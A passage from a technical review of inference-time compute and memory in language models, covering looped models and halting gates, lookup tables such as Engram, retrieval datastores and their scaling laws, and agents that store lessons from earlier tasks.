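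The trouble seems to come from training, when the gate's probabilities also determine how much the loss at each loop counts. If the gate assigns most of its probability to stopping late, the early loops get little training and their answers stay poor. To check this, Popescu and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted new gates. The new gates worked well on a model trained with fixed loss weights, but on a model trained jointly with a gate, they were no better than the original gate.

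Ouro shows a similar pattern on standard multiple-choice tests. Popescu and colleagues compared its gate with simple stopping rules in 12 combinations of model and test. The best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five and used fewer loops in seven. Compared with running all four loops, Ouro's gate reduced the estimated time per question by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 points. These savings are useful, but a maximum of four loops kept them well below the factor of 7 in the example.

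Pagadala tested a more elaborate alternative, a small classifier trained to predict whether Ouro's answer would change in later loops. It did no better than an untrained rule that stops when the answer probabilities barely change between loops. Whether the classifier beat Ouro's gate depended on how strictly Pagadala enforced a one-percentage-point limit on lost accuracy. On a test it hadn't seen in training, the classifier stopped too soon on most questions, and accuracy fell by 3.3 points.

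In open-ended writing, a problem's difficulty hardly affects how much predictions change from loop to loop. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, recorded the leading prediction after every loop in eight models. In six of them, 76 to 89 percent of the tokens in an answer were already final after the first loop. The number of switches between predictions differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels of a mathematics benchmark. The gates also stopped the loops late, three to four loops after the token had settled in Ouro and about 17 loops after in LoopUS.

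A token that settles early may still be wrong, so these figures don't prove that the later loops are useless. But they suggest that hard problems consist largely of individually easy tokens, because a model that writes out its work has already divided the problem into small steps. Harder problems then take more tokens. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the length of correct answers grew roughly as a power of problem size. Larger models solved larger problems, but needed about as many tokens as smaller models for a problem of the same size.

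The best reason to think that the spread of difficulty widens with scale is that the longest chains of thought get longer as models take on larger problems, while simple questions still need only short answers. This makes it more valuable to vary the computation spent on each problem. But reasoning models already do this by varying the length of their chains of thought, so a new halting mechanism would have to improve on that.

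### Extra loops at test time

A user can also run more loops than the model had in training. For language models, the benefit soon ends. Prairie and colleagues found that the loss of their Parcae models after T loops follows

L(T) = L_∞ + Z e^(−zT/μ)

Here μ is the average number of loops in training, and Z and z are fitted constants. Each loop removes a fixed share of the remaining gap between the loss and L_∞. One model with 140 million parameters, trained with about eight loops, had a loss of 3.28 nats after one loop. Three more loops lowered the loss to 2.97, and another four lowered it only to 2.95.

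Under a power law, gains shrink but never quite stop. Under an exponential, they shrink much faster, and in Parcae they levelled off near μ, the number of loops used in training. The limiting loss, L_∞, matches the loss that the training law predicts for a model trained with μ loops, so extra loops at test time can't substitute for training with more loops. Each extra loop also becomes less effective as μ grows, since a model trained with 16 loops needs twice as many at test time as one trained with 8 to come equally close to its limit.

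Some models get worse when they run for more loops than they were trained with. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six loops, although it was trained with four. The 1.4-billion-parameter version's accuracy at predicting the prompt text fell from a peak of 0.605 to 0.580.

Puzzle-solving models behave very differently. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) built InfiLoop, a model with only 7 million parameters. The complete system solves 97.9 percent of Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus. A separate experiment varied only the depth, counted as the total number of layers run, which was 504 in training.

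| Layers run | Multiple of training depth | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 936 | 1.9 | 86.5% |
| 1,872 | 3.7 | 90.9% |
| 3,744 | 7.4 | 92.4% |
| 24,960 | 50 | 92.74% |

InfiLoop keeps improving past 20,000 steps, but very slowly. The first doubling in the table solved a third of the remaining puzzles, while the last increase, to nearly seven times as much computation, solved less than a twentieth. Unusually, the model can run 50 times deeper than in training without getting worse.

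### When later loops undo earlier work

In a typical looped model, the output of each pass replaces the previous state, so a bad pass can overwrite a correct result. Li and colleagues measured this in TRM, the Tiny Recursive Model that Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) introduced in *Less is More*. With the same loop schedule as InfiLoop, TRM's accuracy peaked at 62.2 percent after 468 layers and fell to 58.1 percent after 1,872. In the second half of the run, it changed 21 percent of its correct entries to wrong ones at least once. About a fifth of the puzzles it had solved were wrong again 36 updates later.

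InfiLoop moves the state only part of the way towards each new output:

h_t = h_(t−1) + γ_t (z_t − h_(t−1))

The new output is z_t, and γ_t is a step size between 0 and 1. The model scores each output and compares the score with a fading total of the weights of earlier outputs. The higher the score relative to that total, the larger the step and the less of the old state the model keeps. This takes a fixed amount of memory, however many loops the model runs.

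The scores followed correctness, although training did not explicitly require this. The average step size was about 0.40 while InfiLoop was searching and rose to 0.91 on the update that completed the puzzle. In the comparison where TRM lost a fifth of its solutions, InfiLoop kept all of its own for at least 36 more updates. A version trained without the scores solved 84.1 percent of puzzles instead of 90.9, so taking smaller steps explains only part of the improvement.

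Replacing the state doesn't always cause a decline. When Li and colleagues retrained TRM with its published recipe, it reached 83.65 percent at 24,960 layers. This was well above its usual score of 73.6 percent, but still below InfiLoop's. Evidently the training recipe matters as well as the connection between loops.

Language models, too, sometimes lose correct answers when given more computation. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example where further loops moved a prediction away from the right token. In written reasoning, *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) finds that each addition to a chain of thought helps less than the last, and that long chains are associated with models abandoning correct answers.

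*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) presents a simplified theory in which the same process can converge or deteriorate, depending on a quantity Λ. Further steps amplify the error if Λ is above 1 and shrink it exponentially if Λ is below 1, either to zero or to a floor set by the available information. Parcae's curve resembles the case with a floor, and TRM's decline resembles amplification, although the theory describes neither model directly.

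### Loops and longer answers at equal compute

The fairest test of a looped model compares it with an unlooped model that uses the same inference compute to write more. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) ran this comparison in *There Is No Free Loop*, using Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters. They made each model repeat some of its layers, which raised the computation per token by 25 to 29 percent, and fine-tuned it to reason step by step. They gave the same training to an identical model without the loop, which could use the saved computation to write longer answers.

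| Model | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4 billion | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9 billion | 86.5% | 85.9% |

The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics tests with the same limit on answer length. Only the smallest model improved with the loop. It also did better at equal compute, scoring 48.0 percent against 45.1 for the best unlooped alternative. At 4 and 9 billion parameters, the loop made no significant difference, even before counting its extra computation. This wasn't simply because the tests were too easy, since on harder tests the 9-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 13 points above the 4-billion-parameter one, which left room for a loop to help.

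Part of the small model's problem was that it often didn't finish its answer. Forcing the unlooped model to stop reasoning and answer shortly before the limit raised its score from 44 to 54 percent without extra compute, which is more than the loop achieved. When both versions used this rule, the looped one still scored higher at equal compute, 57.3 percent to 54.8.

These loops were added to finished models and mostly trained on less than half a billion tokens, while Ouro trained on 7.7 trillion. Looping might compare better with writing longer answers in models that loop from the start. The loops also ran on every token alike. Sukthanker and Cameron cite another study of Qwen3 models, TaH2, in which models with a fixed number of loops did worse than unlooped models at equal test-time compute, while varying the number helped. That is some of the most direct evidence that matching computation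 to difficulty matters more than looping itself. Written steps also still have the practical advantage that people can read them.

### From puzzles to language

The most striking results for deep loops come from puzzles and are easy to overinterpret. InfiLoop scored 97.9 percent on Sudoku-Extreme, while DeepSeek-R1, a general model with 671 billion parameters, scored zero. But Li and colleagues trained InfiLoop only on Sudoku for this test, using 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 rearranged versions of each, and trained it separately for the other benchmarks. The general models in the comparison also date from early 2025 and are far behind current ones.

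On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which each task has a different hidden rule, general models are ahead. InfiLoop scores 49.1 percent on the first version and 13.6 percent on the second. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) lists 75.0 and 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, on a semi-private set of tasks. According to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), the small recursive model TRM gets its strong results from recursion combined with heavy use of altered training examples, training signals at many intermediate steps, and pooled answers from many attempts.

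Sudoku is close to an ideal case for looping because the same few rules apply at every step, the model needs no outside facts, and a finished grid either satisfies the rules or doesn't. That clear test may be why InfiLoop could learn to recognise its own solutions. Predicting ordinary text, by contrast, depends heavily on knowledge, and there is rarely one correct continuation. Others had seen open-ended improvement on small artificial tasks, but Prairie and colleagues looked for it in language modelling and didn't find it.

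## What does a large store of looked-up knowledge add?

Looping adds computation to a model without adding parameters, while a lookup memory adds parameters with little extra computation. Doubling the parameters in an ordinary layer doubles the arithmetic per token, but a model reads only a few rows of a lookup table per token, whatever the table's size. Growing the table from a million rows to a billion takes a thousand times the storage but need not take noticeably more arithmetic. Even in a mixture of experts, each expert used for a token multiplies large matrices, while a lookup just returns a stored list of numbers.

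Developers can put a large store of looked-up knowledge inside the network, as a table whose entries are adjusted during training, or outside it, as a searchable collection of text called a datastore.

### Finding a row by its content

A memory layer works like attention, except that its keys and values are trained parameters rather than vectors computed from the text, and each query uses only the few keys that match it best. The difficulty is finding those few, since comparing the query with a million keys would take as much arithmetic as a large layer.

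In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues avoided comparing the query with every key by cutting it in half and keeping two short lists of half-keys. Each list has 1,024 half-keys, and each pair made by taking one from each list corresponds to its own value, which gives about a million values. A pair's score is the sum of its two half-scores, so the best pairs must come from the best few entries in each list. The layer makes 2,048 short comparisons instead of a million long ones and still finds the exact best matches. A 12-layer transformer with such a memory outperformed a 24-layer one without it and ran twice as fast.

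Five years later, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) scaled the idea up by two orders of magnitude in *Memory Layers at Scale*. They attached memories of increasing size to a 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained each version on a trillion tokens, and compared them with a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ten times the compute.

| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
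| 1.3 billion, no memory | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| With 1 million values | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| With 4 million values | 9.8 billion | 14.4 | 51.2 |
| With 16 million values | 35.6 billion | 20.1 | 58.7 |
| With 64 million values | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| 7 billion, no memory | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

Both tests ask for facts, and on TriviaQA the largest memory nearly made up for the tenfold difference in compute. Gains on other tests were smaller. The largest memory raised the score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, from 72.7 to 77.3.

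A memory with a million values raised the TriviaQA score by 10 to 12 points at all four model sizes from 134 million to 1.3 billion parameters, although the values are longer in wider models. More training reduced the benefit on some tests. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a memory raised the MMLU score by 8.8 points after 200 billion training tokens but by only 3.4 after a trillion. This suggests that the memory speeds up the learning of facts more than it increases how much the model eventually knows.

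### How Engram looks up a phrase

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) removed the search in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. Their module Engram, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University, selects its rows using only the wording of the text.

Suppose the model has just read "Alexander the Great". Engram first merges variants of the same token, such as "Great" and "great", which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 percent. It then takes the last two tokens and the last three (a run of n tokens is called an n-gram). About 10 billion pairs and nearly 10^15 triples are possible, far too many for each to have its own row in a table, so a fixed formula called a hash function converts the token numbers into a row number. Unrelated phrases sometimes get the same row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own table. Two phrases that share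 a row in one table will rarely share a row in the others.

The sixteen rows, joined end to end, form one vector, e. It is the same wherever the phrase occurs, so the model has to decide whether it is any use in the present context. Engram multiplies e by two learned matrices to get a key k and a value v, and computes a gate

α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the token's current state, d is its width, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Engram rescales h and k first. It then adds αv to the state, along with a small correction that blends in neighbouring positions. When the stored entry doesn't suit the context, α is close to zero and the lookup has little effect. In sample texts, α was largest at the ends of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "Princess of Wales".

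### A table or more experts?

Cheng, Tian and colleagues trained four models on the same 262 billion tokens. Each used 3.8 billion parameters per token, so each took about 6 × 10^21 FLOPs to train. In the 27-billion-parameter Engram model, they made room for the lookup table by giving the router 55 experts to choose from in each layer instead of 72.

| | Dense, 4B | Mixture of experts, 27B | Engram, 27B | Engram, 40B |
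|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the table | none | none | 5.7 billion | 18.5 billion |
| Validation loss (nats) | 1.768 | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH, varied reasoning | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| TriviaQA, facts | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MATH, competition problems | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

Most of the improvement in loss comes from the experts. Moving from the dense model to the mixture lowered the loss by 0.134 nats, and giving some of the experts' parameters to a table lowered it by another 0.012. The Engram model matched the mixture's final loss, to two decimal places, after 46,000 of the 50,000 training steps, so the table gave roughly a 1.09-fold gain in compute as measured by average loss.

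Test scores rose by more than this would suggest, by 3.0 points on MMLU and 5.0 on BBH. The gain on BBH was larger than the 1.9-point gain on TriviaQA. Each design was trained only once, so differences of a point or two mean little, but Engram beat the mixture on every test the team reported.

At both of the two smaller budgets, the loss was lowest when 75 to 80 percent of the parameters that a token doesn't use were in experts and the rest were in the table. A model with only 40 percent in experts did about as well as one with no table. The loss rose when nearly all of these parameters were in the table, because a table can't compute anything that depends on the wider context.

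At 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, the best split lowered the loss by 0.014 nats, compared with 0.012 at ten times the compute. If the table saved a constant share of compute, the gain should have fallen to about 0.010 nats, assuming the Chinchilla exponent. The slightly larger gain is only weak evidence that the share grows with scale, because the larger mixture-of-experts model was also less sparse.

### Does the gain depend on the size of the model?

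*Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues at Meituan's LongCat team, 2026) tests this more directly. It compares n-gram tables with extra experts at equal total parameters, with every model trained on 300 billion tokens. Adding experts helped most when a model had few of them. Once it had many, further parameters were better put into a table, until the table made up about half of the total.

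As the models grew wider, the table remained better than extra experts at higher ratios of total to active parameters. With 280 million active parameters, the table always did worse than extra experts once total parameters exceeded 30 times the active ones. With 1.3 billion, it was still clearly better at 50 times. However, all these models had the same depth, and the team found that the table helped less in deeper ones. Frontier models are both wider and deeper, so the two effects may partly cancel.

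The gain over a plain dense model shrinks as models grow. Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, added tables to transformers trained on Polish texts from before 1918 and asked how large a plain model would need to be to reach the same loss. With a table about as large as the model, a 16-million-parameter model matched a plain one 1.34 times its size. The multiple was 1.29 at 47 million parameters, 1.20 at 107 million and 1.16 at 349 million. All the models read the same amount of text, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter, but the multiple also fell between models with similar ratios of tokens to parameters.

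The measured gain from adding tables can also depend heavily on tuning. In Kocur's study, the gain was 34 to 54 percent smaller when the learning rate was searched separately for the plain models and the models with tables than when both used one shared rate.

The two sets of results are compatible. Kocur measured what a table adds to a model without experts, while Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured whether adding a table is better than adding more experts, which also brings diminishing returns. A table can add less to a larger model and still be a better use of extra parameters than more experts. Kocur's models are also very small, and the largest was trained on fewer than four tokens per parameter. *Lngram* (2026), which builds its n-grams from the model's internal states instead of its tokens, reports that the method kept its advantage when either the data or the model grew.

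### The law in table size

A developer can also keep the model fixed and enlarge only the table. Cheng, Tian and colleagues raised the number of table entries from 258,000 to 10 million in a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters, 568 million of them active. The loss fell along a straight line on a logarithmic plot and showed no sign of levelling off. Of the two Engram models compared above, the larger has a table 3.2 times the size and a loss 0.012 nats lower, which suggests a slope of about 0.007 nats per doubling of the table.

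This curve relates loss to storage, so it isn't evidence of a higher exponent for compute. But if a developer enlarged the table along with the compute budget, the exponent could appear higher. Under the Chinchilla law, a tenfold increase in compute cuts a reducible loss of 0.23 nats by about 0.07. If the table also grew tenfold, and the effects simply added up, the loss would fall by roughly another 0.02. The loss curve would then look a third steeper, but storage would have to grow tenfold with every tenfold increase in compute, and the straight line would have to hold far beyond the sizes anyone has tested.

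The benefit also depends on how the extra capacity is organised. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) found that adding more hash functions to Engram helped only modestly, while enlarging a representation shared by token pairs and triples lowered the loss more consistently.

### Why a lookup could help with reasoning

Surprisingly, adding a table of phrases improves reasoning more than factual recall. Cheng, Tian and colleagues suggest that this is because the lookup spares the early layers some work. They cite an experiment that decoded a model's representation of the last token in "Diana, Princess of Wales" after each layer. The first layers represented only the country, the fourth and fifth a royal title, and the sixth Diana herself. A table could supply that final representation in one step, leaving those layers free for other computation.

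Provisional predictions read off after the early layers were much closer to the final answer in the Engram models than in the mixture. Engram's internal representations at layer 5 were also most similar to those at about layer 12 of the mixture's 30 layers.

The best position for the table also fits this account. In a 12-layer model, a single table worked best at layer 2, where it lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.770, and it helped less the deeper it was. Layer 1 was slightly worse, presumably because the gate depends on context, which takes at least one round of attention to gather.

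Switching off the table in a trained model cut scores on factual tests to between 29 and 44 percent of their original values, while reading comprehension scores fell only to between 81 and 93 percent. So facts are stored largely in the table, and any benefit to reasoning must be indirect. However, some of the drop may come from the sudden change, because the model never trained without its table.

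Attention may benefit in the same way, since it no longer has to piece together neighbouring words. The mixture and the Engram version that started with the same loss were given identical training on long texts. The Engram version then scored 97.0 on finding several hidden items in 32,000 tokens, compared with 84.2 for the mixture, and 87.2 on tracking variables, compared with 77.0.

These findings show that Engram's layers reach later stages of processing sooner, but not that the layers after them use the extra room to reason. A stronger test would be to add a few layers to the mixture and check whether it improves on the same tasks.

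### Taking the table from a larger model

Engram has to learn its table from scratch, and rare phrases provide few training examples. *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) instead fills a table with the internal states of an already trained model. It takes the million most common token sequences of each length from two to four, runs each sequence through Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and stores the model's internal state at the final token. Building the 3 million entries took about three hours on one A100 processor.

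The smaller model never changes these entries. At each token, it looks for the longest stored phrase that exactly matches the preceding text, then adapts the retrieved entry with a learned matrix and a gate. If nothing matches, it uses an ordinary Engram table.

| Average over nine tests | Mixture of experts | Engram | Memory Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion trainable parameters | 45.6 | 45.0 | 47.0 |
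| 2.8 billion trainable parameters | 52.0 | 52.4 | 53.9 |

In the smaller model, Engram had a lower average score than the mixture across nine tests. Cheng, Guan and colleagues suggest that its small table suffered from collisions, but the whole deficit comes from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions on which Engram scored 47 percent, worse than guessing. On the other eight tests, it averaged about half a point more than the mixture.

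Grafting's lead over the mixture grew from 1.4 points in the smaller model to 1.9 in the larger one, but the larger model also trained on twice as much text, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Training loss fell steadily as the team enlarged the grafted table from 30,000 entries to 300,000 and then 3 million.

The comparison holds trainable parameters equal, but it doesn't count about 12 billion frozen parameters or the compute used to train the larger model. This may be fair for a developer who already has such a model. The usual way to pass on its knowledge is distillation, which trains the small model on the large one's predictions. The team estimates that running the large model over the whole training text would typically multiply the compute by about six. They didn't test distillation, so it might still give a better model.

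A table from one donor, GLM-4.7-Flash, barely helped because many of its entries pointed in nearly the same direction and were hard to tell apart. Entries from deep layers could raise the loss, perhaps because a small model can't use them.

### Searching text outside the model

A datastore keeps knowledge as readable text, which people can correct or extend without retraining the model. An agent can also add to it while working.

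The nearest-neighbour language model, which Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, stores a record for every position in a large text, consisting of the model's internal state at that point and the token that came next. To predict a new token, it finds the records whose states are closest to its present one and sees which tokens followed. It then mixes the two predictions:

p = λ p_neighbours + (1 − λ) p_model

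The weight λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The method improved predictions, especially on unfamiliar subjects, but it needs a record and a search for every token.

RETRO, from DeepMind in 2022, fetched whole passages instead, and the model read them through extra attention layers. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) credits it with showing that a model with a large datastore can match a larger model without one. In 2024, Rulin Shao and colleagues built MassiveDS, a datastore of more than a trillion tokens, and put the passages it returned directly into the prompt. They varied the sizes of the model, training data and datastore, and found that retrieval could improve the best performance available for a given compute budget.

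### How the gain changes with model size

The widest recent measurement is in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025), by Fang, Voice and colleagues at Apple and Stanford. They trained five models with 6.4 to 78 billion parameters and let the models search the collections of text they had trained on. They then calculated how much more training compute a model without retrieval would need to reach the same MMLU score.

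| Parameters | MMLU alone | MMLU with retrieval | Published compute gain | Gain with both scores read off the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

The published gain rises at first and then falls to 2.9. Fang and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that retrieval works better with a more capable model, but both the rise and the fall are partly scatter. The team used a smooth curve fitted to the five plain models to convert the score with retrieval into compute, then compared the result with each model's actual compute. The 12.6-billion model happens to lie above the curve and the largest model below it. The last column uses the curve for the scores both with and without retrieval.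 The early rise then disappears, and the gain settles at about 4.

The gain from retrieval doesn't grow on either calculation. Retrieval acts like a lower coefficient at best, and its contribution to accuracy falls from 11.9 points to 5.5. The figure for the largest model also depends on extrapolating the curve to nearly three times the largest run.

The benefit extended beyond recall. The average published gain was 6.2 for science and mathematics subjects and 2.5 for the humanities. With Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval raised accuracy from 1.5 to 74.0 percent on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. It also added 8 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Worked examples in the fetched text may help with such problems, or the longer prompt may give the model more computation. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised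 the MATH-500 score by about as much as retrieval did. Combining the two raised it by nearly twice as much, so retrieval provides some benefit that voting does not.

### Datastore size, model size and training data

Singh and colleagues trained smaller models, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens, and gave them datastores of up to 20 billion tokens. They measured the loss on the correct answers to nine question sets and fitted a law with three inputs:

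L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C n^(-δ) s^(-ζ) ln(1 + ηr)

P is the Chinchilla formula for a model without retrieval. R is the number of tokens in the datastore, r is R in billions, n is the parameter count in billions, and s is the number of training tokens per parameter divided by 10. A positive δ means that larger models gain less from retrieval, and a positive ζ means that models trained on more tokens per parameter gain less.

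Both were positive on seven of the nine sets. The exceptions, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, test reasoning. On Natural Questions, δ was 0.60, so a model ten times larger gained a quarter as much.

Accuracy showed the opposite pattern, with larger and better-trained models gaining more from retrieval on the six multiple-choice sets. A relevant passage can make the right answer more likely without making it more likely than the wrong ones, and telling the options apart seems to take a more capable model. Fang's models, all larger than these, gained less accuracy from retrieval as they grew. The benefit may peak at a medium size, where a model can use a passage well but doesn't yet know much of what it contains, though no single study covers the whole range of sizes.

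The returns to datastore size diminished quickly. A datastore with one token per model parameter gave a median of 91 percent of the largest gain observed. Under the fitted law, enlarging a billion-parameter model's datastore from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens increases the gain by only about a fifth.

Rare facts may not follow such a smooth curve. In Fang's experiments, accuracy on SimpleQA depended heavily on whether the datastore held all of Wikipedia or only a fraction of it. Singh's datastores were random samples of web text and were small compared with MassiveDS, so a larger or better chosen collection may not plateau as early.

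Singh and colleagues also asked how many tokens of training data each datastore token could replace. On Natural Questions, each could replace 0.2 training tokens for models trained on about one token per parameter, 2.7 at ten tokens per parameter and 13.6 at a hundred. The ratio rises mainly because further training helps less and less, so the rise doesn't mean that retrieval itself becomes more powerful.

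Models can get much of the benefit by looking up text they have already trained on. When the datastore contained only such text, models with at least 728 million parameters still got 72 to 92 percent of the gain. Training evidently leaves a lot of a text's content out of the parameters, or stores it in a form that the model can't easily recall.

### What the FLOP count leaves out

For tables inside the network, the main difficulty is moving data. Berges and colleagues found that reading entries from memory, not arithmetic, limited the speed of their layers. Their processors could read 3.35 terabytes per second, but standard software reached less than 0.4 terabytes per second, so they wrote their own software, which reached 3.

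Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can work them out in advance and fetch the rows from ordinary memory, which is more plentiful than accelerator memory, while earlier layers are still running. Product keys and expert routers lack this advantage because they depend on states that don't exist until those layers finish. An 8-billion-parameter model ran only 2.8 percent slower with a 100-billion-parameter Engram table in ordinary memory. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes keeping such tables in memory that several machines share. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) cites the same ease of offloading as a reason to study n-gram tables for Alibaba's Qwen models.

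A table slows training more than inference, because training must update the table as well as read it. Kocur's models with tables trained more slowly than plain models of the same size, and only 3 to 11 percent faster than plain models with the same loss.

Building and using a datastore takes a lot of compute that training FLOPs don't include. Singh and colleagues indexed their text with an 8-billion-parameter model. Indexing took 12 times as much compute as training their 30-million-parameter model, and a quarter as much as training their 3-billion-parameter model. Retrieval then adds five passages of 900 tokens to the prompt for each question. For a 128-token question, a billion-parameter model needs about 50 times as much compute with retrieval as without. Over a million questions, this comes to only about 2 percent of the training compute, but a popular service may answer that many in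 minutes.

The search also takes time, and the model can't start on the passages until it ends. To speed it up, Singh's team compressed each passage's 4,096-number description to 128 bytes and searched only the 64 most promising of tens of thousands of groups of passages. These shortcuts can miss the best passage. When the team wrote queries that resembled the answer, results improved on knowledge-heavy questions, so imperfect search was limiting the gain.

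Errors can enter even earlier, when the stored text is prepared. Fang and colleagues tested three versions of Wikipedia and got SimpleQA scores of 55.4, 59.1 and 69.0 percent. The best version kept tables and information boxes that the others had often lost. Lookup tables inside the network can also introduce errors through hash collisions, in which different word pairs share a row. Under the formula that Liu, Zhang and colleagues use, all pairs ending in "the" would share just 30 rows if the table were exactly 30 times the size of the vocabulary, so they advise against sizes near a whole multiple of the vocabulary size.

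Finally, a datastore may contain the test questions. Fang and colleagues found 14 percent of MMLU's questions and 32 percent of MATH-500's in commonly used open training data. Removing every document that shared a long run of words with a question hardly changed the MMLU results. On MATH-500 it noticeably reduced the gain but left a clear improvement. Matching exact words can't detect a paraphrased question or a translated solution, so the gains in mathematics are less certain than those in factual recall.

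## Does an agent that writes its own memory improve with experience?

A datastore usually holds text that people wrote, but an agent can also use one to store records of its own work. In most such systems the model's weights don't change, so the agent's success rate can rise from task to task only through the records it writes and later retrieves.

### From one task to the next

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the simpler versions. After the agent attempts a task, a language model reads the log and judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. It then writes a few notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. The notes record strategies to repeat after a success or mistakes to avoid after a failure. The system stores them under an embedding of the task, a list of numbers that places tasks with similar meanings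 close together. For each new task, it finds the most similar earlier task and adds that task's notes to the agent's instructions.

In one example, the agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase on a shopping website. Without memory, it looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the wrong date. With notes from earlier tasks, it opened the full order history and found the right one.

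ReasoningBank only adds notes, while other systems also merge, correct and delete them. Many of these ideas go back to 2023. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes how Generative Agents summarized and reflected on past events, and how Voyager saved a program to its skill library only after running it to check that it worked. MemGPT let the model decide what to keep in its context and what to move to outside storage.

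Later systems differ mainly in what they store. Some keep raw logs, which preserve every detail but are long and noisy. Systems such as Mem0 and Zep extract short facts from a conversation, while ReasoningBank distils general strategies. Others store reusable code, which is precise but helps only when a later task has the same structure. Between tasks, an agent can also train its weights on its experience. It then doesn't need to retrieve anything, but a bad lesson is hard to find and undo.

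### How large the gains are

Ouyang and colleagues tested their system on 684 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Success rose from 40.5 to 48.8 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7 to 53.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7 to 46.3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Flash, storing raw logs instead gave 42.1 percent, and storing successful routines gave 44.1. The notes helped the agent take fewer steps, and total token use rose by only 4.3 percent. The judging model was right 73 percent of the time on the shopping tasks, but in simulations the agent did about equally well with any judging accuracy from 70 to 90 percent.

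Memory also increased the gain from extra inference compute. On the shopping tasks, making five attempts and choosing the best raised success from 39.0 to 42.2 percent without memory, and from 49.7 to 55.1 percent with it. Part of the larger gain may come from better notes, because the agent with memory also compared its five attempts before writing its notes.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, ACE, that keeps all the lessons in one growing "playbook" that the model reads before every task. The model attempts a task, criticizes its attempt and proposes additions, which ordinary code then merges into the playbook. Each entry includes a count of how often it helped or misled the model. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4 to 59.5 after a warm-up on separate training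 tasks, and to 56.1 when the playbook started empty.

*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a broader test with newer models, found much smaller gains. It ran five memory methods, including ReasoningBank and ACE, on 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks. The agents never saw the correct answers. Depending on the setup, they kept a separate memory for each benchmark, carried one memory through the benchmarks in turn, or received all the tasks in mixed order.

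| Model | Score without memory | Gain, separate memories | Gain, benchmarks in turn | Gain, mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.8 | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6 | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9 | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 |

The gains are averages over the five methods, and they are small enough for chance to matter. The scores without memory appear to come from a single run per model, so an error in one of them would shift a whole row. The gains also varied by method. ACE gained 2.3 points with separate memories but lost 1.3 in mixed order, where its playbook filled up with advice about unrelated tasks. A-Mem, which retrieves only the notes that seem relevant, did best in mixed order, with a gain of 2.2 points.

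ReasoningBank gained less than 2 points on average in each arrangement, far below its original result. One likely reason is that an agent in the original experiment was given about 180 tasks on each of the main websites, while here it was given only 50 from each benchmark.

### Success against the number of earlier tasks

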